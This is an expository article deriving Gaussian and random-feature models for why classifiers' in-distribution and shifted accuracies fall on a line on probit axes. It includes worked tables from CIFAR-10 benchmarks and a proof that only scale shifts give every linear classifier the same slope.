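# Gaussian and random-feature models of the linear relation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy

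## The observed pattern and the concepts needed to model it

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. It might label a photograph by the animal it shows, or a tissue sample by whether it contains a tumour. Its builders normally test it on examples held back from the same source as the training data. In use, it is also applied to data from other sources, such as another hospital or camera, and there it usually makes more mistakes. Statisticians describe a source of data by a probability distribution and call a change of source a distribution shift. A classifier's in-distribution accuracy is the share of correct predictions on new data from the training distribution, and its shifted accuracy is the same share on data from a different, fixed distribution.

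Suppose a few hundred classifiers, all trained on data from the same source, are plotted as points with in-distribution accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical axis. For many pairs of datasets, the points fall close to a straight line, although nothing in the definitions of the two accuracies requires this. The line is not the diagonal on which the two accuracies would be equal. For these pairs, two classifiers with the same in-distribution accuracy have nearly the same shifted accuracy, however differently they work internally. A few mathematical models are simple enough that one can calculate when such a line must appear and what determines its slope.

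### The line in the data

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) provides an early and very clean example. The researchers built new test sets for two standard collections of photographs, CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger images in a thousand classes), and copied the original collection procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy still fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the ranking of the models hardly changed. On CIFAR-10 the new accuracy was roughly 1.69 times the old one minus 72.7 points, and on ImageNet the slope was 1.11. Both slopes are above 1, which means that the better models lost less accuracy.

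Such a line cannot hold at every accuracy, since the CIFAR-10 formula gives a shifted accuracy of about −5% when in-distribution accuracy is 40%. The usual remedy is to rescale both axes with the probit, Φ⁻¹. This is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function Φ, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The probit maps 50% to 0, 84.1% to 1 and 97.7% to 2, so the rise from 50% to 84.1% covers the same distance on the axis as the much smaller rise from 84.1% to 97.7%. It maps 100% to infinity. Recht and colleagues found that their lines fitted better on this scale.

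Seven of their CIFAR-10 models show the difference. The last two columns below give the scores predicted for the five middle models by a straight line between the top and bottom models, drawn once on ordinary axes and once on probit axes.

| Model | In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Line on ordinary axes | Line on probit axes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid network | 98.4% | 95.5% | (end point) | (end point) |
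| Shake-shake network | 97.1% | 93.0% | 93.2% | 92.6% |
| Wide residual network | 95.9% | 89.7% | 91.1% | 90.2% |
| 110-layer residual network | 93.5% | 85.2% | 86.9% | 85.7% |
| VGG network | 93.0% | 84.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Early convolutional network | 88.5% | 77.5% | 78.2% | 77.4% |
| Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | (end point) | (end point) |

The straight line on ordinary axes is too high for all five models between the end points, by as much as 1.7 points, as expected if the points follow a curve. The probit line misses by at most 0.5 points. The new CIFAR-10 test set has only 2,000 images, so each shifted accuracy is uncertain by about a point or more, and seven models are weak evidence on their own. The slope also depends on the axes, since the line through the same two end points has a slope of 1.75 on ordinary axes and 1.00 on probit axes. On the probit scale, every model in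 the table loses about the same amount, between 0.42 and 0.47.

The broadest evidence comes from *Accuracy on the Line*, in which Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and fitted lines on probit axes. They report R², the share of the variation in the vertical scores that the line explains. R² is 0.995 over 1,060 models for CIFAR-10.1, the new CIFAR-10 test set of Recht and colleagues, and 0.996 over 219 models for ImageNet-V2, its ImageNet counterpart. It is 0.984 for satellite images from later years, where the shifted score is accuracy on the worst-performing world region.

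These numbers are hard to explain because the models behind them are so varied. Nearest-neighbour methods, kernel machines and logistic regression lie on the same line as deep networks. Miller and colleagues also varied one thing at a time, using CIFAR-10 and a second reproduction of its test set, CIFAR-10.2. They changed the hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as model size and strength of regularisation), tested networks after every pass through the training data, and trained on random subsets of 1% to 80% of the training set. Each change moved models along the same line, with an R² of 0.99.

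Other shifts give no such line. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue images, the shifted data come from a hospital absent from the training set. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% in-distribution accuracy on this dataset had shifted accuracies from about 50%, the level of random guessing, up to 95%. Some artificial image corruptions also give loose clouds of points, and plain Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 images, which the mathematical models specifically address, gives one of the loosest. On other shifts, the relation is tight but curved. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, trained 500 models per dataset on mixtures of 90% majority and 10% minority examples and tested them on equal shares of both. The curve bent more when the training data contained a stronger spurious correlation, meaning a link between a label and a cue that isn't part of what defines it,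 such as between "cat" and an indoor background.

Extra training data from a third source can also move a model off the line. Researchers measure such departures by effective robustness, which is how far a model's shifted accuracy lies above the line that other models follow. In the table, the wide residual network is 0.5 points below the probit line, so its effective robustness against that rough baseline is −0.5 points. The measure requires enough models to estimate the baseline. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) applies it on probit axes, but only as a secondary check, because its 24 models cover too narrow a range of accuracy to determine a line.

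More recent work still finds the pattern in most standard tests but draws weaker conclusions from it. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) finds it in most leading shifted datasets and takes this as a sign that those datasets leave out the harmful shifts in spurious correlations. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.86 on a full set of shifted chest X-rays. But an algorithm that searched for exceptions found a subset of 55,000 X-rays, about three quarters of the set, on which the correlation was −0.60. These papers' standard for being "on the line" is also much looser, since any correlation above 0.3 counts, and even a correlation of 0.86 gives an R² of only 0.74.

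### Why distance-based bounds predict no line

Learning theory had an answer to the question of shifted accuracy long before these plots, and it is correct as far as it goes. Call the training distribution P and the shifted one Q. The input-label pairs that a given model gets right form a set A, so its in-distribution accuracy is P(A) and its shifted accuracy is Q(A). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap |P(A) − Q(A)| over all possible sets A. Since the model's own set is one of these, it follows at once that

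|in-distribution accuracy − shifted accuracy| ≤ distance(P, Q).

Sharper theorems depend only on the differences between P and Q that the classifiers can detect, but the inequality keeps the same general form. On the plot, it corresponds to a band around the diagonal.

That band is wide for CIFAR-10. The random-features model dropped by 12.5 points, so the distance is at least 0.125 if we take the measured accuracies at face value. The pyramid network, at 98.4%, could then score anywhere from 85.9% to 100% on the new images, and the VGG network, at 93.0%, anywhere from 80.5% to 100%. Under this bound, the weaker model could overtake the stronger one. The accuracies could also follow a line of almost any slope within the band, a curve, or no pattern at all. A larger shift widens the band further. Bounds of this type make precise predictions only when the distance is so small that the two accuracies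 nearly coincide, as Miller and colleagues point out, but the observed line is precise and well away from the diagonal.

Deriving a line requires further assumptions about the data or the models. Two other explanations exist besides the Gaussian and random-feature models. Recht and colleagues derive a probit line by assuming that example difficulty is normally distributed, with a mean and spread that change with the shift. In *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, Mania and Sra (2020) show that accuracies must lie near a line if models make similar errors and the shift is not too large.

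### Linear models, random features and large dimensions

In the mathematical models, each input is a vector x of d numbers instead of a photograph. A linear classifier has a weight vector θ of the same length. It computes the weighted sum θᵀx = θ₁x₁ + … + θ_d x_d and predicts the label +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. Multiplying θ by a positive number doesn't change the predictions, so only the direction of θ matters. Different training methods give different directions, and each direction corresponds to one point on the plot.

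Linear regression uses the same kind of sum to predict a number, and its score is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between prediction and truth. The labels in these models come from a true coefficient vector β*, usually with added random noise, and training estimates β* from n examples. The ratio c = d/n is the number of unknown coefficients per example.

Training often minimises the squared error on the training examples plus a ridge penalty, which is a constant times the sum of the squared weights. For a single example with input (1, 1) and label 2, the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all fit perfectly, so minimising squared error alone does not determine the weights. With a penalty constant of 1, the solution is (2/3, 2/3), which is smaller but fits less well. As the constant shrinks to zero, the solution approaches (1, 1), the perfect fit with the smallest sum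 of squared weights. This is called the ridgeless limit, and it is unique even when infinitely many choices of weights fit the data perfectly.

Random-feature regression passes the input through N fixed random nonlinear functions, then uses ridge regression to find the best weights on their outputs. A typical function takes a random weighted sum of the inputs and replaces negative results with zero (ReLU). This makes the model a two-layer neural network in which training changes only the last layer. The predictor can therefore be a nonlinear function of the input, but the mathematics is still that of linear regression. The bottom row of the table above is a real model of this family, and it roughly follows the same pattern as the deep networks.

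The number of random features N is also the number of trained weights, so model size is easy to vary. The overparameterization ratio N/n is the number of random features per training example. A model is overparameterized when this ratio exceeds 1, since it then has more trained weights than training examples and can in general fit the training labels exactly. Modern networks are often overparameterized, although under older statistical theory such models should predict poorly.

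Exact formulas for the error of such a model are messy at finite sizes because the training sample and the features are random. They simplify in the proportional limit, in which d, n and N grow together with fixed ratios. For example, d = 500, n = 1,000 and N = 2,000 give c = 0.5 and N/n = 2, and multiplying all three sizes by 10 or 100 leaves these ratios unchanged. At the original sizes, two training samples give visibly different test errors. At 100 times those sizes, the random differences have almost averaged out, and the test error is close to a value that depends on the sizes only through their ratios. The more familiar limit, with d fixed and n growing to infinity, would be useless here because linear regression would recover β*, leaving no spread of good and bad models to plot.

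The regression models also allow only covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the rule that gives the label from the input stays the same. For example, a wildlife camera moved to a darker forest takes different pictures, but a picture of a fox should still be labeled "fox". The classification model, in which inputs are normally distributed around one of two opposite class means, does not generally meet this restriction, because changing the means or the noise usually changes the probability of each label at a given input.

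The calculations therefore lead to two kinds of line. For linear classifiers on Gaussian classes, the score is accuracy and the line holds on probit axes. For linear and random-feature regression, the score is squared error and the line holds on ordinary axes, with the better models at the lower left. Squared error has no upper limit, so its axes don't need to be stretched near a maximum. Neither result can replace the other, because a model can do very well on one score and badly on the other. Suppose the true labels are +1 and −1 and a regression model outputs +0.1 and −0.1, always with the correct sign. Its accuracy as a classifier is 100%, but its mean squared error is 0.81, hardly better than the 1.00 it would get by answering zero every time.

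## Linear classifiers on two Gaussian classes: deriving the probit line

Miller and colleagues derive a probit line for one of the simplest noisy classification problems. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Given the label, the input x follows a normal distribution with mean yμ and variance σ² in each of its d coordinates. The inputs therefore form two round clouds centred on μ and −μ. This is the Gaussian class model with Σ equal to the identity. The classifier predicts the sign of θᵀx, with no intercept.

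### The accuracy of a linear classifier

A prediction is correct exactly when yθᵀx is positive. To find how often that happens, write the input as x = yμ + σg, where g is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers. Since y² = 1,

yθᵀx = θᵀμ + σyθᵀg.

The first term is the same for every input. In the second, θᵀg = θ₁g₁ + … + θ_d g_d is a sum of independent normal variables, so it is itself normal, with mean 0 and variance θ₁² + … + θ_d² = ‖θ‖², where ‖θ‖ is the length of θ. The factor y only flips its sign, which makes no difference to a distribution symmetric around zero. So yθᵀx is normal with mean θᵀμ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖. A normal variable with mean m and standard deviation s is positive with probability Φ(m/s), which gives

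in-distribution accuracy = Φ(θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖)).

The probit is the inverse of Φ, so the probit of the accuracy is θᵀμ / (σ‖θ‖). This signal-to-noise ratio is the distance from the class mean to the classifier's decision boundary, measured in standard deviations of the noise. In this model, the probit therefore recovers the quantity that determines the accuracy, as well as stretching the axis near 100%.

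For example, in two dimensions with μ = (1.2, 0.9) and σ = 1, the weights (1, 0) use only the first coordinate and give a ratio of 1.2, or 88.5% accuracy. The weights (0, 1) give 0.9, or 81.6%. Weights in the direction of μ, such as (4, 3), are the best possible, with a ratio of 1.5 and 93.3% accuracy. The weights (1, −1) are nearly perpendicular to μ and give a ratio of 0.21, or 58.4%.

The same ratio equals (‖μ‖/σ) times the cosine of the angle between θ and μ, so accuracy depends on the classifier only through that angle. In two dimensions only two directions make a given angle with μ, but in a thousand dimensions infinitely many do, so two classifiers can weight the inputs very differently and still have the same accuracy.

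The derivation hardly changes when the Gaussians aren't spherical. *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) gives the version for a general covariance σ²Σ, where √(θᵀΣθ) replaces ‖θ‖.

The missing intercept matters more. With an intercept, one class gains margin and the other loses it, so the accuracy is the average of two different values of Φ, and the probit of an average is not the average of the probits. Suppose the ratio is 2 and the intercept shifts the boundary by one noise standard deviation. The accuracy is then the average of Φ(3) and Φ(1), or 92.0%. If the distance between the class means shrinks by 30%, the accuracy falls to the average of Φ(2.4) and Φ(0.4), or 82.4%. Without an intercept, the same shift would reduce an accuracy of 92.0% only to 83.7%. The two classes here are mirror images, so a sensible training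 method is unlikely to produce a large intercept, and Miller and colleagues fit none in their simulation.

### From one distribution to the other

The shift in Miller and colleagues' model replaces μ and σ by

μ' = αμ + τΔ and σ' = γσ,

where α, γ and τ are fixed positive numbers. (They write β for τ.) The signal factor α moves the two class means closer together or further apart, and the noise factor γ widens or narrows the clouds. Δ is a random direction, that is, a vector of length 1 that is equally likely to point anywhere in the d-dimensional space. The term τΔ pushes one class mean a distance τ in that direction and the other class mean the same distance the opposite way.

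The shifted data are again two round clouds, so the accuracy formula still applies, with μ' and σ' in place of μ and σ:

probit of shifted accuracy = θᵀμ' / (σ'‖θ‖) = (α/γ) · θᵀμ/(σ‖θ‖) + (τ/(γσ)) · θᵀΔ/‖θ‖.

The first term on the right is α/γ times the probit of the in-distribution accuracy. Under a scale shift, where τ = 0, the second term is zero and every linear classifier lies exactly on a line of slope α/γ.

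This calculation does not depend on how the classifier was trained. The line would be the same for weights from logistic regression on a million examples, ridge regression on thirty, or a random number generator, because a scale shift multiplies every classifier's signal-to-noise ratio by the same number. The model thus reproduces, for linear classifiers, the single line that Miller and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 across different training choices.

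The line has no intercept either. As Baek and colleagues note, randomly chosen classifiers are right half the time on average on both distributions, so the line passes through the point where both accuracies are 50%. Lines for real datasets need not pass through that point. The seven CIFAR-10 models tabulated earlier have a nearly constant probit loss, which corresponds to a slope of 1 and an offset of about −0.45. A line with no offset would need a slope of 0.79 to fit the best of them and 0.58 to fit the worst. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the two-class formula doesn't strictly apply to it, but a scale shift still cannot produce a constant offset. Miller and colleagues allow a free offset as well as a free slope in their conjecture about real datasets.

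### Why a random direction hardly matters

The error term is τ/(γσ) multiplied by θᵀΔ/‖θ‖, the component of Δ along θ. This component can easily be 0.9 or −0.9 in two dimensions, but it is nearly always tiny in high dimensions. The squares of the d coordinates of Δ sum to 1, and the coordinates all have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. A typical coordinate therefore has magnitude about 1/√d, which is 0.1 when d = 100 and about 0.003 when d = 100,000. A random direction in high dimensions is thus nearly always almost orthogonal to any direction fixed beforehand.

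Miller and colleagues' Theorem 1 makes this precise. If θ does not depend on Δ, then for any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of Δ,

|probit of shifted accuracy − (α/γ) · probit of in-distribution accuracy| ≤ (τ/(γσ)) · √(2 log(2/δ)/d),

where log is the natural logarithm.

The proof takes three steps. By the formula above, the left-hand side equals τ/(γσ) times the absolute value of the component of Δ along θ. Because Δ is equally likely to point in any direction, rotating the space so that θ lies along the first axis changes nothing, and the component along θ has the same distribution as the first coordinate Δ₁. It remains to bound the probability that Δ₁ is large, and a standard inequality does this:

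probability that |Δ₁| > z ≤ 2e^(−dz²/2).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for z gives z = √(2 log(2/δ)/d), which is the square root in the theorem.

*An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry* (Ball, 1997) gives a short geometric proof of the inequality. The directions with Δ₁ > z form a cap on the unit sphere. The cap's share of the sphere's surface equals the share of the solid ball that lies in the cone joining the cap to the centre. If z is at most 1/√2, this cone fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − z²), centred on the axis at height z. Volume in d dimensions grows as the d-th power of the radius, so the cone takes up at most (1 − z²)^(d/2) of the unit ball, which is no more than e^(−dz²/2). The cap on the opposite side gives the factor 2. The d-th power makes the bound fall quickly as d grows. For example, shrinking a ball's radius by 1% removes 2%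 of its area in two dimensions but 63% of its volume in a hundred.

With τ = 0.5, σ = γ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.5 × √(7.38/d), which is about 0.14 at d = 100 and 0.004 at d = 100,000. The bound is somewhat loose. For large d, the coordinate Δ₁ is close to normal with standard deviation 1/√d, so 95% of directions give a deviation below about 0.10 at d = 100.

A scatter plot contains many models, and a guarantee for one of them isn't enough. Suppose there are 1,000 classifiers, none of which depends on Δ. Apply the theorem to each with δ/1,000 in place of δ. The probability that at least one of them breaks its bound is at most the sum of the 1,000 individual probabilities, which is δ again. Mathematicians call this a union bound. It doesn't require the classifiers to be independent of one another, so they may share training data. The price is small, because δ enters only through a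 logarithm under a square root:

| Dimension d | Bound for one classifier | Bound for all of 1,000 classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.136 | 0.230 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| 100,000 | 0.004 | 0.007 |

A thousand classifiers cost a factor of 1.7, and a million would cost only 2.2.

The condition that θ not depend on Δ holds for every training method that uses only data from the training distribution. It can fail if some training data come from near the shifted distribution, or if someone chooses Δ to hurt a particular classifier. The linear relation can also fail if the shift changes the shape of the Gaussians.

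The theorem also helps assess a later claim about ensembles, which add up the outputs of several models. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) uses the same Gaussian model to argue that an ensemble of linear classifiers deviates from the line of slope α/γ by no more than its members do on average. The proof assumes that the members' weight vectors have nearly equal lengths and nearly the same direction. Without the second assumption, the claim can fail. For example, if two weight vectors of length 1 are at right angles and each has a component a along Δ, their sum, rescaled to length 1, has a component of √2 times a.

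If Δ is uniformly random, ensembling also doesn't increase the expected deviation from the line. The ensemble is another linear classifier whose weights don't depend on Δ, so its deviation has the same distribution as any single member's. An ensemble can still improve accuracy by moving along the line. Suppose two classifiers each have 80% in-distribution accuracy, and their weight vectors are orthogonal and equally long. Adding the vectors doubles the signal but multiplies the noise by only √2, so the ensemble reaches 88.3%, and its shifted accuracy rises as the line predicts.

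### A worked case with slope 0.7

If α = 0.7, γ = 1 and we ignore the error term, the class means move 30% closer together and the noise is unchanged, so each probit shrinks by 30%. For example, an in-distribution accuracy of 90% has a probit of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.90, so the shifted accuracy is Φ(0.90), or about 82%.

The last column below gives the local slope on ordinary axes, which is the number of points of shifted accuracy that come with one extra point of in-distribution accuracy.

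| In-distribution accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Loss in points | Local slope on ordinary axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 0.0 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 64.3% | 5.7 | 0.75 |
| 80% | 72.2% | 7.8 | 0.84 |
| 90% | 81.5% | 8.5 | 1.06 |
| 95% | 87.5% | 7.5 | 1.40 |
| 99% | 94.8% | 4.2 | 2.78 |

The local slope follows from the chain rule. If z is the probit of the in-distribution accuracy and m = α/γ, the shifted accuracy is Φ(mz), and its rate of change with respect to Φ(z) is

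m · e^((1 − m²)z²/2).

The slope of shifted accuracy against in-distribution accuracy is m at z = 0. For m below 1, it increases without limit as z rises from 0. With m = 0.7, the slope reaches 1 at an in-distribution accuracy of about 88%, where the gap between the two accuracies is largest in percentage points. Near 95%, a one-point gain in in-distribution accuracy corresponds to a gain of about 1.4 points in shifted accuracy.

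So a researcher who tests only good models and plots them on ordinary axes would find a slope above 1 (about 1.5 between the 90% and 99% rows), even though the probit slope is 0.7. The better models lose fewer percentage points of accuracy under the shift, but they lose more on the probit scale, where the drop is 0.38 at 90% accuracy and 0.70 at 99%. Their error rates also grow by a larger factor, more than 5 for the 99% model compared with less than 2 for the 90% model. Both the percentage-point and probit comparisons are arithmetically correct, so a slope is little evidence of robustness unless the axes are also given.

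Over a narrow range, the two kinds of line are hard to tell apart. At 95%, the straight line through the 90% and 99% rows misses the true shifted accuracy by only 1.4 points. Mania and Sra report a similarly small difference for real ImageNet models, where the R² is 0.988 on ordinary axes and 0.998 on probit axes. They suggest that the better fit on probit axes may be a coincidence of where the models fall within the looser bounds of their theory.

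### The simulation

Miller and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data with d = 100,000, α = 0.7, τ = 0.5 and γ = 1. The class mean μ was a random vector of length 1. They trained logistic regression and ridge regression with a wide range of penalties, and computed each classifier's accuracy exactly from the formula. The points lie close to the predicted line of slope 0.7.

The simulation used d = 100,000 and σ = 10^(−1.5), or about 0.032, so the bound of about 0.004 that the table gives for this dimension with σ = 1 does not apply. The factor τ/(γσ) is 15.8, and the bound for one classifier is 0.14, the same as for d = 100 with σ = 1. The two bounds match because dimension matters only through the product σ√d, the typical length of the noise vector, which equals 10 in both cases. A higher dimension therefore does not by itself make the line tighter if the noise per coordinate shrinks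 as coordinates are added. A deviation of 0.14 in either direction would be visible on a plot, since the shifted accuracy of a classifier with 90% in-distribution accuracy could then be anywhere from 78% to 85%. Typical deviations are smaller, around 0.05, or a little over one percentage point at that level.

Even so, the prediction is far more precise than any bound based on the distance between the distributions. The shift moves each class mean by about 0.58, which is 18 times the noise standard deviation, so the two distributions barely overlap and their total variation distance is nearly 1. The distance-based inequality then allows a classifier with 90% in-distribution accuracy to have any shifted accuracy.

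So little noise also makes the task very easy. The best classifier's accuracy would have a probit of 1/σ, about 32, so it would almost never be wrong. To get a range of accuracies, the researchers trained on only 30 to 100 examples and restricted each model to the first k coordinates, with k between 50 and 3,000. With 50 coordinates, even ideal weights reach only about 76% accuracy. The theorem also covers these models, because ignoring a coordinate is the same as giving it a weight of zero.

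Miller and colleagues also tested two kinds of nonlinear classifier, to which the theorem does not apply. Nearest-neighbour classifiers copy the label of the closest training example, or take a majority vote among the closest three. Random forests combine the votes of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single coordinates. They label the random forests "random features" in their figure caption, but both the main text and the description of the simulation refer to random forests, with 3, 30 or 100 trees. Both kinds of classifier follow the same line as the linear ones.

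The result for the nonlinear models is more informative than the result for the linear ones. The linear models' accuracies are computed from the same formula the theorem uses, so their agreement with the line confirms only that the error term is as small as the proof requires. Miller and colleagues estimated the nonlinear models' accuracies on fresh samples, and these could have fallen off the line. They suggest that a similar analysis might work if the decision boundary of such a model becomes nearly linear in this setting, but they don't prove that it does. The idea is plausible for nearest neighbours. With one training example per class, the boundary is exactly the flat surface halfway between the two examples, and with more examples it consists of many flat pieces. The setting also favours the conjecture because the best possible boundary between two spherical Gaussians with equal variance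 is flat, so a nonlinear classifier that learns the task well has to come close to a linear one.

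## Which shifts give every linear classifier the same slope

The line of slope α/γ was derived for spherical clouds, in which the noise is equally strong in every direction, but real inputs are seldom like that. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so the overall brightness of a patch varies much more than its fine detail. When the noise is unequal, a shift can hurt some classifiers far more than others, even if they have the same in-distribution accuracy.

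### The slope of a single classifier

Let the inputs of class y be normal with mean yμ and a general covariance matrix Σ, which now includes the factor σ². After the shift, the mean is yμ' and the covariance Σ'. The weighted sum θᵀx has variance θᵀΣθ before the shift and θᵀΣ'θ after it, so the two probits are

θᵀμ/√(θᵀΣθ) and θᵀμ'/√(θᵀΣ'θ).

Dividing the second by the first gives

shifted probit / in-distribution probit = (θᵀμ'/θᵀμ) · √(θᵀΣθ / θᵀΣ'θ).

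On probit axes, this ratio is the slope of the line from the point where both accuracies are 50% to the classifier's point. The first factor depends on how the shift changes the class means, and the second on how it changes the noise.

Under a scale shift, μ' = αμ and Σ' = γ²Σ. The first factor is then α, the second is 1/γ, and θ cancels. Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*, state the Gaussian result in this form, with no random direction and no error term. They also claim that the line is perfect only under such a shift, as do Baek and colleagues for arbitrary collections of linear classifiers. This converse has a short proof.

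### Why only scale shifts work

Suppose that some line with slope m and intercept b fits every linear classifier without an offset, so that

shifted probit = m · in-distribution probit + b for all θ.

Replacing θ by −θ reverses the classifier's answer on every input, so an accuracy of 80% becomes 20% and both probits change sign. The equation becomes −(shifted probit) = −m · (in-distribution probit) + b. Adding this to the original equation gives 0 = 2b, so the intercept is zero.

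Now suppose m is nonzero. The shifted probit is then zero for exactly the same θ as the in-distribution probit, so θᵀμ' = 0 whenever θᵀμ = 0. The weight vectors with θᵀμ = 0 form the hyperplane perpendicular to μ. Since μ' is also perpendicular to this hyperplane, it must be a multiple of μ, say αμ.

With μ' = αμ, the terms θᵀμ cancel for every θ off the hyperplane, and squaring what remains gives

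θᵀΣ'θ = (α/m)² · θᵀΣθ.

Both sides are continuous in θ, so the equation also holds on the hyperplane. The values of θᵀΣθ determine every entry of a covariance matrix Σ. A θ with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere gives a diagonal entry, and a θ with two 1s then gives the off-diagonal entry for those two coordinates. So Σ' = γ²Σ with γ = |α/m|, and the shift is a scale shift.

If m = 0, both shifted class means are zero, so every classifier scores 50% and the line is flat for any Σ'. If α is negative, the shift swaps the two classes, so every classifier that was better than guessing becomes worse than guessing.

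With two or more dimensions, the same conclusion follows even if the line holds only for all weight vectors in some small region around one classifier. Both probits are analytic functions of θ, meaning that power series represent them locally, and two such functions that agree throughout a small region agree everywhere. A special collection of classifiers can still follow a line under some other shift, for instance if they all have the same ratio, but the explanation then has to include how training selects the weights.

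### The intercept on real benchmarks

Lines fitted to real data do have nonzero intercepts. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports the slope and intercept on probit axes for eight shifts. In the six with a strong correlation, the intercepts range from −0.31 to −0.16.

The proof above does not rule this out, because most of these datasets have more than two classes. With ten classes, reversing the weights does not turn an accuracy of 80% into 20%. Random guessing is a better reference point. With ten equally common classes, it scores 10% on both test sets, and the probit of 10% is −1.28. A line of slope m through that point has the intercept −1.28(1 − m). For ImageNet's thousand classes, the intercept is −3.09(1 − m).

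| Shifted test set | Fitted slope | Fitted intercept | Intercept of a line with this slope through random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 | −0.216 | −0.202 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 | −0.287 | −0.297 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.834 | −0.228 | −0.213 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial snow | 0.762 | −0.289 | −0.305 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.946 | −0.309 | −0.167 |

The four CIFAR-10 lines pass within 0.02 of the guessing point, so their intercepts are roughly what one would expect if a classifier with chance accuracy stays at chance after the shift. (For CIFAR-10.1, this fit is more reliable than the earlier estimate from seven models.) The ImageNet-V2 line misses the point by 0.14. The CIFAR-10 result rests only on the fitted lines, since no theorem here covers ten classes. The tissue images of Camelyon17 do have two classes, and their fitted intercept is only 0.046, but the linear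 fit is too poor (R² = 0.263) for that intercept to mean much.

### Two features with unequal noise

A two-dimensional example shows how a shape shift breaks the linear relation. Let μ = (2, 0.5) and Σ = diag(4, 0.25). Each feature's signal equals its noise standard deviation, which is 2 for the first feature and 0.5 for the second, so a classifier that uses either feature alone has a probit of 1 and an accuracy of 84.1%.

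Adding independent noise of variance 1 in every direction (isotropic noise) changes the covariance to diag(5, 1.25). The first feature's probit falls from 1 to 2/√5 = 0.89, and the second's falls from 1 to 0.5/√1.25 = 0.45. Doubling Σ, by contrast, divides every probit by √2. The table compares the two single-feature classifiers with three that use both features.

| Weights θ | In-distribution accuracy | With isotropic noise added | Ratio of probits with noise added | With Σ doubled |
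|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 84.1% | 81.4% | 0.89 | 76.0% |
| (0, 1) | 84.1% | 67.3% | 0.45 | 76.0% |
| (1, 4) | 92.1% | 78.8% | 0.57 | 84.1% |
| (1, 1) | 88.7% | 84.1% | 0.82 | 80.4% |
| (1, 16) | 88.7% | 71.0% | 0.46 | 80.4% |

Doubling Σ preserves the ranking of the classifiers, as does any scale shift with positive α, but the added noise changes it. The weights (1, 4) are the best possible on the original data, where they beat the first feature alone by eight points, but they do worse than that feature under the noise.

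For added noise of variance v, the general ratio simplifies to

1 / √(1 + v · ‖θ‖²/θᵀΣθ).

θᵀΣθ/‖θ‖² is the variance of the original noise in the direction of θ. In the example, it lies between 0.25 and 4, so with v = 1 every linear classifier has a ratio between 0.447 and 0.894. On the plot, the possible points fill the wedge between the lines with these two slopes. The ratio is the same for all θ only if the original noise has the same variance in every direction, as Miller and colleagues prove for this kind of shift. They suggest that unequal variance is one reason Gaussian noise disrupts the linear relation for CIFAR-10 images, and they tested this idea with noise whose covariance matched that of the images.

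The wedge also measures how far a shape shift can move classifiers off a single line. Suppose Σ and Σ' have the same axes, with variance λ along an axis before the shift and r after it, and the class means do not change. Then θᵀΣ'θ/θᵀΣθ is a weighted average of the ratios r/λ, with weights that depend on θ. If r/λ is between 1.9 and 2.1 on every axis, all slopes lie between 0.69 and 0.73, and the plotted points would look like a line.

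### Why a ridge penalty helps against added noise

The last two classifiers in the table have the same in-distribution accuracy, but their accuracies under noise differ by 13 points. The classifier with weights (1, 16) relies mainly on the second feature, whose signal is so small that it needs a large weight to affect the prediction. That weight also amplifies the noise the shift adds.

A ridge penalty discourages exactly this. Suppose ridge regression predicts the labels ±1 from unlimited training data, with κ as the penalty constant. The solution points in the direction of

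(Σ + κI)⁻¹μ,

where I is the identity matrix. Without a penalty, this is Σ⁻¹μ, the direction of the most accurate linear classifier for noise with covariance Σ. Adding isotropic noise of variance κ to the data would replace Σ by Σ + κI. So ridge regression on the original data finds the classifier that would be best if someone had added noise of variance κ. In the example, κ = 0 gives the weights (1, 4). Setting κ = 1 gives (1, 1), the best possible choice for the shifted data, although training used none of them. A huge penalty gives the direction of μ itself, with an in-distribution accuracy of 85.5% and a shifted accuracy of 82.7%, which is past the optimum but still better than no penalty.

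The ridge solutions form the upper edge of the cloud of points for every in-distribution accuracy between that of the direction μ and the maximum (85.5% to 92.1% in the example), whatever the variance of the added noise. If we rescale each weight vector so that θᵀμ = 1, fixing the in-distribution accuracy also fixes θᵀΣθ, and the shifted accuracy is highest for the θ with the smallest ‖θ‖². Minimising ‖θ‖² under these two constraints, with a Lagrange multiplier for each, gives the ridge direction (Σ + κI)⁻¹μ for some κ.

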